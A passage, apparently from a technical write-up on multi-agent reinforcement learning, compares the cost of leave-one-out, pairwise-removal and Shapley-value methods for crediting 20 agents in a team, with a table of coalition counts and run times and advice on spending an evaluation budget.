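For a trained team, the choice depends on what the developer wants to know. The table gives rough times for 20 agents at 3.6 seconds per episode, the speed of the Harvest runs.

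| Question | Method | Coalitions | Episodes for each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would the team lose without one agent? | Leave-one-out | 21 | 100 | 2 hours |
| Which pairs of agents back each other up? | Also remove every pair | 211 | 100 | 21 hours |
| How should the result be divided? | Shapley values by regression | 2,000 | 10 | 20 hours |
| What is the exact division? | Full Shapley formula | 1,048,576 | 1 | 44 days |

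The regression row uses fewer episodes per coalition because luck also averages out across coalitions. Its 2,000 coalitions match the 100 evaluations per player in the tests of OddSHAP. The full formula would take 44 days, and its scores would still be exact only if the outcomes involved no luck.

With up to about ten agents, a developer who wants Shapley values should usually evaluate every coalition and repeat the smallest and largest ones most often. These results also provide the leave-one-out scores, the Banzhaf index and the interaction index. If each run costs several dollars, leave-one-out is the sensible place to start, and the developer can spend the rest of the budget on runs that remove suspected duplicate agents together.
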